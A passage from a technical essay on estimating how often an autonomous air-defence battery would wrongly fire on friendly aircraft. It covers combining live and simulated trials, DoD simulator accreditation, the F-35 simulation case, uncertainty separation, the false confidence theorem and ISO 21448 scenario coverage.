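(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between live and simulated results. Live trials alone would give Var(F)/n, so the square brackets show what the simulator adds. When k is much larger than n, they come close to 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.19, and 300 live trials give the same precision as 300/0.19, or about 1,600.

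| Correlation | What 300 paired live trials are worth, with ample simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 301 |
| 0.6 | 470 |
| 0.9 | 1,600 |
| 0.995 | 30,000 |
| 0.9995 | 300,000 |

The battery needs 300,000 trials. For simulation to make the programme's 300 live trials as informative as that, the correlation between simulated and real failures would have to be 0.9995. If the simulated and real batteries fail equally rarely, a correlation of 0.9 means that about nine in ten real failures also occur when engineers simulate the same encounter. Only live trials can reveal the remaining tenth. The programme also cannot estimate this correlation from its 300 trials, because every live result was the same.

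Luo and colleagues found widely varying correlations between real and simulated results. For a self-driving car's distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the correlation between real drives and their simulated reconstructions was 0.995. With 138 such pairs and 781 additional simulated scenes, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot's error in following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs to 200 pairs reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, partly because those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate.

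Both quantities are continuous, so every trial carries some information. The battery's threat score is continuous too, and 300 paired trials might well estimate its average very precisely, but an average of 0.3 doesn't show how often the score passes 0.9. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates average performance and may miss safety-critical problems, and they leave measures of tail risk to future work. The method also assumes that both the live and simulated encounters come from the conditions the system will meet in use, but test teams tend to favour interesting ones.

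### Bounds that depend on smoothness

Another approach is to limit the simulation error separately for each situation. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for two models of the same robot, a simple set of equations and a detailed simulator with random noise. Let x be the robot's current state, such as its position and heading, and u the command it receives. The equations predict the next state f(x, u). The simulator gives a next state that also depends on the noise, with an average of E[f̂(x, u)]. A *simulation-gap function* γ satisfies

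|E[f̂(x, u)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state and command, with a stated probability. The procedure is:

1. Choose a grid of states so dense that every possible state lies within a distance ε of some grid point.
2. At each grid point and for each command, run the simulator many times, average the results and subtract the prediction of the equations.
3. Fit a function that is at least as large as the difference at every grid point, with a margin for sampling error.
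4. Add a further margin for the states between grid points.

The last step depends on *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that moving the starting state by a distance d changes the result by at most L × d, for some fixed number L. Without this assumption, the gap could be small at every grid point and large between them. The sampling margin also assumes that the variance of the simulator's results stays below a known limit.

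The same reasoning applies to the battery's average threat score. Suppose engineers compare the real and simulated averages at every whole degree of descent angle and find a difference of at most 0.02. Any angle in between is at most half a degree from a tested one, so if neither average changes by more than 0.03 per degree, the two differ there by at most 0.02 + 0.015 + 0.015 = 0.05. Wherever the simulated average is below 0.85, the real average must be below the firing threshold of 0.9.

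In one case study, Sangeerth and colleagues steered a small wheeled robot past obstacles. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs when its controller allowed for the gap but not for random noise. It had no collisions in 1,000 runs with a new controller that used the stochastic gap function, and the theory guaranteed with about 96% probability that the robot's average path would be safe.

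This is an advance for designing controllers, but it doesn't bound the battery's failure rate. The guarantee compares equations with a simulator and assumes that the simulator is close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring that gap with real-world data to future work. The guarantee also covers only average behaviour, and a battery whose average score is safely below 0.9 can still fire when noise pushes a single score above that threshold.

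The smoothness assumption is harder to defend for a weapon than for a wheeled robot. The decision to fire is a jump by design, since the battery holds fire at a score of 0.899 and fires at 0.901. The score may also jump if the software suddenly reclassifies an aircraft. Sangeerth and colleagues consider the assumption unrestrictive because engineers can estimate L from data, but those data would miss a jump between two tested points. The grid also becomes too large to manage when many conditions matter. Halving its spacing takes 8 times as many points with three variables and 1,024 times as many with ten. The robot had three variables, and collecting its data took 8.7 hours.

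### From ordinary conditions to rare ones

A simulator can match every average and still get the failure rate badly wrong, because a difference in spread that hardly matters near the average can matter greatly in the tail. Suppose that the threat score for a certain kind of airliner is normally distributed with a mean of 0.7, both in the simulator and in reality. If the standard deviation is 0.04 in the simulator and 0.06 in reality, the simulated battery fires on about 0.3 of these airliners per million and the real one on about 430 per million, or about 1,500 times as many.

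This error is easy to detect if the programme records the scores as well as whether the battery fired. With 300 live scores, engineers can estimate the standard deviation to within about 8%, which is more than enough to tell 0.04 from 0.06. In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends comparing the variability of live and simulated results as well as their means. Recording scores is probably the best use of the live trials, because the number of failures will almost certainly be zero.

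Estimating a failure rate from the scores still requires extrapolation. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.04, the 8% uncertainty alone allows a range of about 0.03 to 2 failures per million. Any rate in that range would still be acceptable for the battery, but the calculation assumes that the normal curve holds five standard deviations from the mean, where nobody has observations. He and colleagues discuss *extreme value theory*, which replaces the normal curve with a family of curves for the largest values in a sample. Researchers have used it to estimate crash rates from near misses. He and colleagues caution that its assumptions may not hold in most practical cases, and that errors in fitting the curve also affect the result.

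The larger problem is that rare failures often involve different physics from ordinary traffic. In a steep descent, for example, radar hits the aircraft from an unusual angle. Two simulators could treat level flight identically but differ on steep descents, with the battery firing on 5% of aircraft with dead transponders in one and 50% in the other. Both would pass the same comparison with 300 ordinary live trials, but one would put the contribution of this class at 5 per million and the other at 50. To choose between them, engineers need measurements of steeply descending aircraft or a well-tested physical theory of how such aircraft reflect radar. Agreement between the simulators is no reassurance if both omit the same phenomenon.

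Research on driverless cars gives some reason to expect such mismatches. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. It cites work in which only some failures found in simulation also occurred on the physical vehicle, and in which different simulators gave different results for the same driving system. Most of the studies try to reduce the gap, typically by making scenarios, other road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 of the 235 report more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. The review stresses that a smaller discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would produce the same verdict. A more realistic radar picture, for example, may not change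 whether the battery fires.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

A simulator can produce a failure that would not happen in reality (a false alarm) or miss one that would. False alarms waste engineers' time, but they tend to get noticed. If a search finds that the simulated battery fires on diving aircraft, engineers are likely to check by flying a drone along the same path. If the real battery holds fire, the programme has evidence of an error in its simulator. A missed hazard looks like any other safe run, so nobody has a reason to test it live, and counting it as safe lowers the estimated failure rate.

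If engineers use live trials only to confirm simulated failures, they will learn how many of those failures are false alarms but not how many real failures the simulator misses. They should also run some trials in conditions that the simulator rates as safe, particularly where its models are weakest. In addition, they should recreate every known accident and near miss in the simulator and check whether the weapon fails there too.

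Zhao and colleagues' test treats errors in both directions alike, and they suggest changing it to reflect this asymmetry. In their example, the original simulator erred in the dangerous direction, producing fewer near misses than occurred on the road. It would still fail a one-sided test, which checks only whether the simulated rate is too low by more than 2 points, because it would reach only 83% confidence. If the simulated rate had instead been 1.15 points too high, the simulator would have passed with over 99.9% confidence.

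False alarms can do harm too. Engineers who try to fix a fault that the real battery doesn't have may make it slower to fire on steeply descending aircraft, some of which will be attackers, and the battery's requirement does not cover that harm.

### How the US military accredits a simulator

Department of Defense policy requires verification, validation and accreditation for any simulation that supports the department's decisions. Verification means checking that engineers built the simulator as specified. Validation means checking that it represents the real world well enough for its purpose. Accreditation is the official decision to accept it for that purpose only. A simulator that is good enough for training the battery's crew may be unfit for estimating how often the battery fires on airliners.

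The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement, and warns that relying too heavily on simulated results can lead to unexpected behaviour in the field. It recommends using government-owned simulators, so that the developer's goals do not influence the evaluation, and running the weapon's actual software in them where practical. Running the actual software makes the simulation more faithful but can make it much slower, because some decision software is designed to run only in real time. If each of the battery's encounters lasts a minute, a million of them would take nearly two years on one machine.

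Binding rules for simulations that stand in for live operational tests are in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). This manual requires the following:

- The organisation that will accredit the simulator sets the criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept.
- Testers collect live data under conditions that match the simulated ones and justify the amount statistically.
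- Nobody may validate a simulator with data that engineers used to build, fit or train it.
- Reports give separate estimates of statistical uncertainty, which more samples can reduce, and systematic uncertainty, which does not depend on the number of samples.
- Engineers compare the simulator's predictions with later live tests and update it.

The rule against validating the simulator with the data used to tune it would weaken the bound for the battery. If engineers use 200 of the 300 live trials to tune the radar model, only 100 remain for validation, and 100 trials without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 100.

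Under the manual, testers should also collect live data to minimise extrapolation. Where they have none, they may validate parts of the simulator separately, rely on physical laws or ask experts to review the results, but they must explain the limitations. In some cases, the lack of live data may prevent accreditation for those conditions. This is sensible, but the manual sets no numerical limit on the uncertainty, so the battery's programme would have to decide how large a simulation error is compatible with 1 failure in 100,000. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can also waive the rule that accreditation must come before the simulated runs that count.

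The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends practices but requires none. It covers methods for choosing test conditions, comparing live and simulated distributions, and comparing predicted probabilities with yes-or-no results. The last of these fits the battery's problem, but 300 live tests in which the battery did not fire would be about equally consistent with a predicted failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 10,000.

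### The F-35 simulator

The most prominent recent case is the Joint Simulation Environment, which the Pentagon used to complete operational testing of the F-35 fighter. The F-35 is not autonomous, but its testers faced a similar problem. They needed to know how it would perform against dense modern air defences that no test range could reproduce. Pilots therefore flew 64 of the required missions in networked simulators, as well as flying real aircraft.

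The live part of the evaluation began on 5 December 2018 with the first open-air mission, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The simulator was far behind. The F-35 programme office had taken over its development from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in 2015, and DOT&E reported repeated delays from then on. In its report for 2022, DOT&E still considered the planned completion date of August 2023 at risk, because testers might find more deficiencies and validation might take longer.

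Validation compared the simulator with data from F-35 flight tests, for individual components and for the whole aircraft. The Georgia Tech Research Institute helped analyse the component systems and the *sensor fusion*, the software that combines readings from different sensors into one picture. The institute describes the simulator as less noisy than the flight tests. That difference may not matter when judging whether a mission succeeds, but it could hide most of the failures of a battery that fires when a score crosses a threshold.

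In late 2022, the test team recommended an approach to validation and accreditation that AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, calls non-traditional. The testers joined the validation team and took over management of the simulator programme, which sped up the work. The executive committee for the F-35's operational tests accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, and the last of the 64 missions ended on 21 September. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the manufacturer had by then built more than 900 of the aircraft, although the results were meant to inform the decision on full-rate production.

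The flight tests could confirm how the sensors and their combined picture behaved in conditions that a range can offer. The 64 missions included denser defences than that, so that part of the result depends on the models of enemy radars and missiles and on how all the parts work together. Building a simulation from separately tested parts is reasonable when no better test exists, and the department's manual allows it. But the 64 missions were used to judge how well the F-35 fights, not to bound the probability of a rare failure. Even with a perfect simulator, if a failure had occurred in none of them, the rule of three would limit its probability only to about 5% per mission.

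## Separating chance variation from lack of knowledge

After accounting for the operational profile and the simulator's error, a programme might report that it expects 2.1 wrongful engagements per campaign. That figure could describe a battery that fires on about two friendly aircraft in a typical campaign, or one that will probably fire on none but may have an undiscovered fault that would make it fire on twenty. A commander would prepare differently for each, so analysts need to show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge.

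*Aleatory uncertainty* is variation from one demand to the next that remains even for someone who knows all the probabilities. If exactly 1 aircraft in 10,000 has a dead transponder and is diving, nobody can predict whether the next aircraft will be one of them. *Epistemic uncertainty* is lack of knowledge about the probabilities, the models or the system, which evidence could reduce. Doubt about whether the share is 1 in 10,000 is an example. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer.

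### Whether the distinction is fundamental

The division between chance variation and lack of knowledge looks doubtful for software, because a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes software experts who concluded that it was meaningless to speak of a program's reliability. It is now widely accepted that the term is meaningful, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when those inputs will arrive.

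*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classifies an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise, so the label depends on the modeller. For example, the battery's 5% firing rate looks like chance until engineers also record the angle of descent. Since the battery fires only on the steepest dives, part of the apparent chance was ignorance about the angle. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) likewise concludes that changing the model can turn either kind of uncertainty into the other.

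Practice varies on whether to separate chance variation from lack of knowledge. According to *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis*, the Bayesian school holds that a single probability distribution can represent any uncertainty, whatever its origin. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of a National Research Council review, explains that the American method for assessing earthquake hazards requires treating the two separately. A report on nuclear risk by PNNL, a US national laboratory, mentions a third view, that the label given to an uncertainty is unimportant if it doesn't affect any decision.

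The boundary between chance variation and lack of knowledge may be a modelling choice, but it affects decisions about the battery because some unknowns take a new value for each aircraft and others take the same value for all of them. Radar noise varies from one aircraft to the next, so its effects largely average out over 20,000 demands, but an error in the radar model affects all 20,000 in the same way. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on each other, and that analysts may overlook this dependence if they mislabel the uncertainty.

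### Two-loop simulation

Two-loop simulation keeps the two kinds apart:

1. List the unknowns that stay the same throughout a campaign, such as the share of the failing class and the real firing rate on it.
2. In the *outer loop*, choose one value for each, either by drawing from a distribution that expresses the analysts' beliefs or by stepping through a range.
3. In the *inner loop*, hold those values fixed, simulate many demands and calculate the failure probability.
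4. Record the result and go back to step 2.

The output is a family of failure probabilities, one for each combination of values. Suppose the analysts consider three shares and two firing rates, and ignore failures on other traffic. In failures per million demands, they get:

| Share of the failing class | Battery fires on 5% | Battery fires on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
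| 1 in 500 | 100 | 200 |

A single-loop simulation that picked a new combination at random for every demand would return the average of about 78 per million. That average would not show that the battery meets its requirement in two of the six cases.

The obvious drawback is that a thousand outer draws with a million demands each would take a billion runs. The programme can avoid most of them by reusing runs when only a class's share changes, but a different radar model requires new simulations. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes averaging over the aleatory inputs and then analysing only the epistemic ones. In the table, the share can change the result by a factor of 20 and the firing rate by a factor of 2, so better data on transponders would probably be more useful than better data on the firing rate.

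### Probability boxes

If the analysts step through a range without saying which values are more likely, the result is an interval, here 5 to 200 failures per million. They can carry the interval through to the number of wrongful engagements in a campaign, whose expected value then lies between 0.1 and 4:

| Wrongful engagements in a campaign | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
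| None | 2% | 90% |
| At most 1 | 9% | 99.5% |
| At most 3 | 43% | nearly 100% |
| At most 5 | 79% | nearly 100% |

These two columns form a *probability box*, or p-box, a pair of curves that bound an unknown cumulative distribution. This one is *parametric* because it assumes that failures are independent once the rate is fixed, and that assumption determines the shape of the distribution. A *distribution-free* box allows any distribution between the two curves.

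Small uncertainties in the inputs can produce a very wide range of failure probabilities. Li and colleagues consider a structure with an average strength of 50 and an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If both quantities are normally distributed, the structure fails with a probability of 2.7 in 1,000. They then let both averages and the standard deviation of the strength vary by 10%, and the standard deviation of the load by 25%. The failure probability then ranges from about 0.05 in 1,000 to 28 in 1,000. Dropping the assumption of normal distributions widens this range only slightly. They judge the range too wide to be useful and recommend finding out which further data would narrow it.

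Intervals make sense when nobody can defend a distribution. Treating every rate between 5 and 200 per million as equally likely gives a 97% probability that the battery exceeds its limit of 10, while treating every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely gives 81%. Both assumptions seem equally neutral, so choosing between them is arbitrary, and an interval avoids the choice. According to *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, engineers seem to be moving towards a consensus that probability theory suits aleatory uncertainty but that epistemic uncertainty may need another method.

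However, an interval doesn't show which values inside it are plausible. Unlike Bayesian distributions, p-boxes have no built-in way to incorporate new data. Designing only for the upper end of an interval can also be too cautious. For the battery, a reasonable compromise would be to use a distribution for the firing rate, which drone flights can measure, and an interval for the share of dead transponders, which depends partly on the enemy.

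### Two risks with the same average

Suppose the analysts are 90% confident that the failure rate is 5 in a million. They give the other 10% to the possibility that the simulator misses a cause and the rate is 1 in 1,000. The average is

0.9 × 5/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/10,000,

or 2.1 expected wrongful engagements per campaign. A battery with a known rate equal to this average carries a very different risk:

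| | Known rate | 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful engagements per campaign | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Chance of none | 12% | 81% |
| Chance of ten or more | under 0.01% | 10% |

The uncertain battery will most likely complete its campaign without a wrongful engagement, but there is a 10% chance that the expected number is about 20.

About 96% of the average comes from the 10% doubt, so refining the figure of 5 in a million with more simulated runs would achieve little. Bishop and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an expert is confident to degree 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, and says nothing more, the probability of failure on a random demand could be as high as

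x + y − xy.

Some assessors have reasoned that if they are 99% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, they can safely treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. But the formula gives a worst-case probability of failure of about 1 in 100, which is ten times higher. This worst case assumes that the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. Conservative Bayesian inference is similarly pessimistic, though evidence of failure-free operation can make its estimates less so.

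The battery's 300 clean live trials do little to reduce the doubt. A battery with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass them all 74% of the time, and the better battery almost always would. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the simulator missed a cause falls from 10% to

0.1 × 0.741 / (0.1 × 0.741 + 0.9 × 0.9985) ≈ 7.6%.

The average failure rate falls to about 81 in a million, still eight times the limit. Bringing it within the limit would take about 3,100 clean trials, enough to reduce the doubt to 0.5%. Trials reduce the doubt only if the missed cause can occur on the test range. If the cause is a type of jamming that only the enemy uses, peacetime trials leave the doubt at 10%.

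Trials aimed at a suspected cause are far more efficient, but they are possible only once someone has thought of that cause. Suppose the engineers suspect the radar model is wrong in heavy rain. If they are right, the real battery fires on 10% of aircraft in such rain, and this accounts for the whole rate of 1 in 1,000. Thirty clean trials in heavy rain would then cut the doubt to just under 0.5%, as much as 3,100 ordinary trials would.

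Combat also provides evidence. If the battery fires on the first friendly aircraft it meets, the probability that the simulator missed a cause rises from 10% to 96%. A commander who switches off the autonomous mode after the first wrongful engagement reduces the expected number per campaign from 2.1 to about 0.19. With a known rate of 1 in 10,000, the same rule would reduce the expected number only to about 0.88, and the failure would add no information about the rate. But the rule requires operators to notice the mistake quickly, and the first aircraft may be a full airliner.

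### Identical software across a force

The doubt about one battery applies to every battery with the same software. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, an Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) study for the Pentagon, that machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes. This could lead to what they call coherent failures, possibly simultaneous, across an operating force.

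Suppose ten batteries each fight one campaign. If all ten use the same software, there is a 90% chance that the expected number of wrongful engagements across the force is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 200. If ten independent teams wrote the software instead, each with its own 10% chance of a missed cause, the expected total is still about 21. The chance that at least one battery has a missed cause rises to 65%, but the chance that all ten do falls to 1 in 10 billion. Buying more batteries with the same software therefore does not spread this risk.

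Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen describe this dependence. If the failure rate is fixed, one battery's failure doesn't change the probability of another's. But an analyst who doesn't know the rate and learns that one battery has fired on a friendly aircraft should raise the estimated chance of failure on the next demand, at any battery in the force, from about 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 1,000. Human crews aren't fully independent either, since they share training and doctrine.

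Simultaneous failures would also make it harder to limit the damage by halting the batteries after the first one. If a weather front or a new jamming signal reaches all ten batteries within the same hour, several may fire before the commander receives a report.

Common causes limit the benefit of a separate safety channel too. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through a system with a complex main channel and a simple backup that may be perfect. Let C be the probability of a common cause that defeats both. The probability of failure on a random demand is then

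C + (1 − C) × P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

If each of the last two probabilities is 1 in 1,000, their product is only 1 in a million. In the example, C is 1 in 100,000, the lowest value that assessors may claim in the British nuclear industry, so the total is 11 in a million. This would put the battery just over the limit, and the common cause would account for ten of the eleven. One possible common cause is a requirement that the designers of both channels misunderstood.

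### How worse data can lower the computed risk

Treating ignorance as chance can also make a danger seem to disappear. The standard example is satellite collisions, which Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) analyse in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*.

Suppose analysts estimate how far apart two satellites will be at their closest approach. The satellites collide if the true distance is less than R, their combined radius. The estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ in each of two directions. If the best estimate is a distance of zero, the usual calculation gives a collision probability of

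1 − exp(−R²/2σ²).

| Measurement error σ | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| R/2 | 86% |
| R | 39% |
| 3R | 5% |
| 10R | 0.5% |

In every row, the best estimate is a direct hit. But as the tracking gets worse, the calculation spreads the probability over a larger area, so less of it falls within the small region where the satellites would collide. This effect is called *probability dilution*. When σ is ten times R, an analyst will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the data, even if they are about to collide.

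Balch and colleagues contrast measurement error with real randomness. If two satellites on a collision course each fire their thrusters in a random direction, they will probably miss each other. Adding noise to the measurements doesn't change the satellites' paths, but the calculation of collision probability treats both cases the same way.

The *false confidence theorem* generalises this. Choose any true value of the unknown quantity, a high degree of belief such as 99%, and a high frequency such as 99%. There is then always some false proposition to which the analyst will give at least 99% belief in at least 99% of possible data sets. The proof is short:

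1. Assume that the analyst's probability density has no infinitely high peaks.
2. Draw a region around the true value so small that, for at least 99% of data sets, it contains no more than 1% of the probability.
3. Since probabilities sum to 1, the analyst gives at least 99% to the proposition that the true value lies outside the region. That proposition is false.

The theorem applies to Bayesian posteriors and to most other ways of expressing ignorance as a probability distribution. (Lambertenghi and colleagues use "false confidence" differently, for what happens when a simulator is more benign than reality.)

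Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, point out that such false propositions matter only when somebody cares whether they are true, as with "the satellites will miss each other". They found the worst cases among nonlinear functions of several unknowns. The distance between two satellites is such a function, and so is the battery's failure rate, which multiplies uncertain frequencies by uncertain firing rates.

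### Replies to the theorem

Commenters on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* give several Bayesian replies. One is that a low collision probability is correct when the data are poor, because most pairs of satellites don't collide. If the prior matches how often satellites actually pass at each distance, about 0.5% of the passes with a computed probability of 0.5% will end in a collision. Another commenter compares the theorem to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole after the shot. Before the shot, it would have been reasonable to be nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. This commenter adds that poor data only make decisions worse, so the calculation gives nobody a reason to discard good measurements.

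The prior may also be at fault. Martin (2019) notes in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* that the standard collision calculation uses a flat prior, which treats all relative positions as equally likely. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a 2015 blog post, *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities*, that priors meant to convey no information tend to produce conclusions that are too strong, and that informative priors tend to give weaker and more plausible ones. His post isn't about satellites.

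In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) give a frequentist reply. They also blame the combination of a vague prior with a nonlinear quantity, but they would replace the Bayesian posterior with a *confidence distribution*, a curve whose intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. They simulated two satellites that would only just collide, with 100,000 data sets at each noise level. As the noise grew, the Bayesian analysis gave a higher probability of a miss, while their method wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only about 5% of the time. For one data set, the Bayesian probability of a collision was just under 5%, while their method gave 22%. Their guarantee covers only statements that the distance between the satellites lies in some interval.

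Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite that contains its true position with a stated confidence, and moving a satellite whenever two regions overlap. If each region misses the true position 1% of the time, at most about 2% of close approaches will end in a collision. But when tracking is poor, most of the manoeuvres will be unnecessary.

The main disagreement is over what a probability should guarantee. The Bayesian probability can be right on average over many satellites, but that does not help the operator of one that is on a collision course. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced assessors already know about this problem, so they use a high computed probability to identify dangerous approaches but do not treat a low one as proof of safety.

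### When weapon testers would face this problem

Poor data can lower the computed risk through dilution. This happens when failure depends on an unknown quantity lying within a narrow range and analysts represent their ignorance of it with a wide distribution, which puts little probability in that range. When the evidence is a count of failure-free trials, however, having fewer trials raises the upper bound on the risk.

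An enemy jammer is a likely case. Suppose jamming makes the battery fire on 5% of friendly aircraft, but only when the jammer's frequency, power and pulse rate each fall within a particular tenth of their plausible range. If the analysts treat the three settings as independent and every value as equally likely, the chance of this combination is 1 in 1,000, and the computed failure rate is 50 in a million. Now suppose they lose confidence in their intelligence and double the width of all three ranges. The chance falls to 1 in 8,000 and the computed rate to about 6 in a million, so the battery now meets its requirement only because the analysts are less certain about the enemy.

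The Bayesian advice to use an informative prior would help if someone had good intelligence on the jammer. But the defence that the figures are right on average is much weaker here than it is for satellites. Satellites pass each other often enough for analysts to check a prior against the record, while there is no comparable record of wars against this enemy and its jammer.

Analysts can see the problem in a two-loop simulation if they vary the jammer's settings in the outer loop. The results then include a rate of 5 in 100 for settings in the dangerous region, and widening the ranges does not remove it. The analysts still can't say how likely those settings are, but they can show the commander what would happen and ask the intelligence services about three specific numbers.

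## What scenario coverage shows about conditions nobody listed

The analysts can ask for three numbers about a jammer only because somebody has thought of it. An *unknown unsafe condition* makes the battery fire on friendly aircraft, but nobody has identified it, so no operational profile includes it. Test programmes often try to deal with such conditions through *coverage*, the share of a defined set of scenarios that engineers have tested. High coverage shows that they have tested most of the scenarios on their list, but the list may omit the dangerous condition.

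### The four areas of ISO 21448

The best-known scheme for reasoning about unknown conditions comes from the car industry. ISO 21448, an international standard (ISO, 2022), covers road vehicles that can be dangerous even when nothing in them has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The circumstance that sets off such behaviour is called a *triggering condition*. A dead transponder combined with a steep descent is a triggering condition for the battery.

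The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the battery, the four areas might look like this:

| | Battery holds fire | Battery fires |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Airliner on the standard approach | Dead transponder in a steep descent |
| Unknown | Glider crossing the zone at dusk | Helicopter releasing flares while a friendly jammer is on |

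Nobody on the programme has considered either scenario in the bottom row. Testing moves scenarios to the top row by revealing them, and repairs move them from the right column to the left by making them safe. If engineers keep doing both, the set of unknown unsafe scenarios should shrink.

However, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Greatly shrinking the unknown unsafe area may therefore remove very little risk, just as repairing many faults may.

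The standard therefore also requires manufacturers to show, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets their acceptance criterion, but it is much less clear about how to show this. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk but offers no measure of whether a set of scenarios is complete. The paper reviews 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concludes that existing techniques do not produce scenarios that satisfy the standard. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) examines the standard's clauses on evaluating hazards, analysing their causes and planning tests, and finds that none requires anyone to express risk as a number.

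An annex does give an example with numbers. It sets

acceptable rate of harm = R × P(someone is exposed) × P(nobody prevents the harm) × P(the harm is severe),

where R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. Engineers solve this for R and then test for −ln(1 − α)/R hours without seeing the behaviour, where α is the required confidence. At 95%, this is 3/R, the rule of three again. Suppose the battery's requirement limited the number of aircraft shot down instead of fired on, and one wrongful launch in four hit its target. The battery could then fire wrongly 4 times in 100,000 demands, and the test would take 75,000 clean demands instead of 300,000.

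Putze and colleagues object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. They also object that its other probabilities depend on the system's own choices. A car that takes motorways more often, for example, will meet more lorries. Their corrected formula adds up the contributions of every identified combination of triggering condition, behaviour and event, on the assumption that no other combination causes harm. An unlisted condition therefore still adds nothing to the total.

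The standard covers only series-production road vehicles. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Anyone who applies its scheme to a weapon has to account for adversaries who try to make the weapon fail.

### What coverage measures count

The simplest measure is a *parameter grid*. Engineers choose a range for each quantity, divide it into steps, and count how many of the resulting cells they have tested. Zhao and colleagues give several reasons to doubt coverage figures, including that this division is arbitrary. If the battery's engineers divide descent angles from 0 to 90 degrees into three steps, one run in each gives 100% coverage. With one-degree steps, the same three runs give 3%.

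A full grid soon becomes too large, so engineers may instead count the combinations of factors their runs cover. Ten conditions with five values each have only 1,125 pairs of values, and one run exercises 45 of them. A few dozen well-chosen runs can cover every pair. Those runs would include a dead transponder in a steep descent once or twice. Since the battery fires on only 5% of such aircraft, the battery would probably pass, and the engineers would mark its one known fault as covered. Failures that require three particular values together may not come up.

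*Scenario categories* group encounters by description. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) labels driving data with tags such as "braking" or "leading vehicle", searches for combinations of tags, and counts how often each combination occurs per hour of driving. Coverage is the share of categories that testing has included. The counts also provide the frequencies that grids and pairs lack, but only for situations the tags can describe, so a programme with no tag for flares will not find a category that involves them.

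### Why full coverage gives no failure probability

Even if the list of conditions is complete, passing a test in every category is weak evidence about a system's failure rate. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared testing every class of a program's inputs with testing inputs drawn at random. They found that dividing the inputs into classes is of little value, contrary to most people's intuition.

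Suppose the battery's engineers divide all traffic into 1,000 classes, run one demand in each, and see no failures. If airliners on the standard approach are one class and make up half of all traffic, that half gets only one test. A battery that fires on 95% of these airliners and on nothing else has a 5% chance of passing, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the overall failure rate is at most 47.5%. If they had drawn the 1,000 demands at random from the operational profile, seeing no failures would have given an upper bound of 0.3%.

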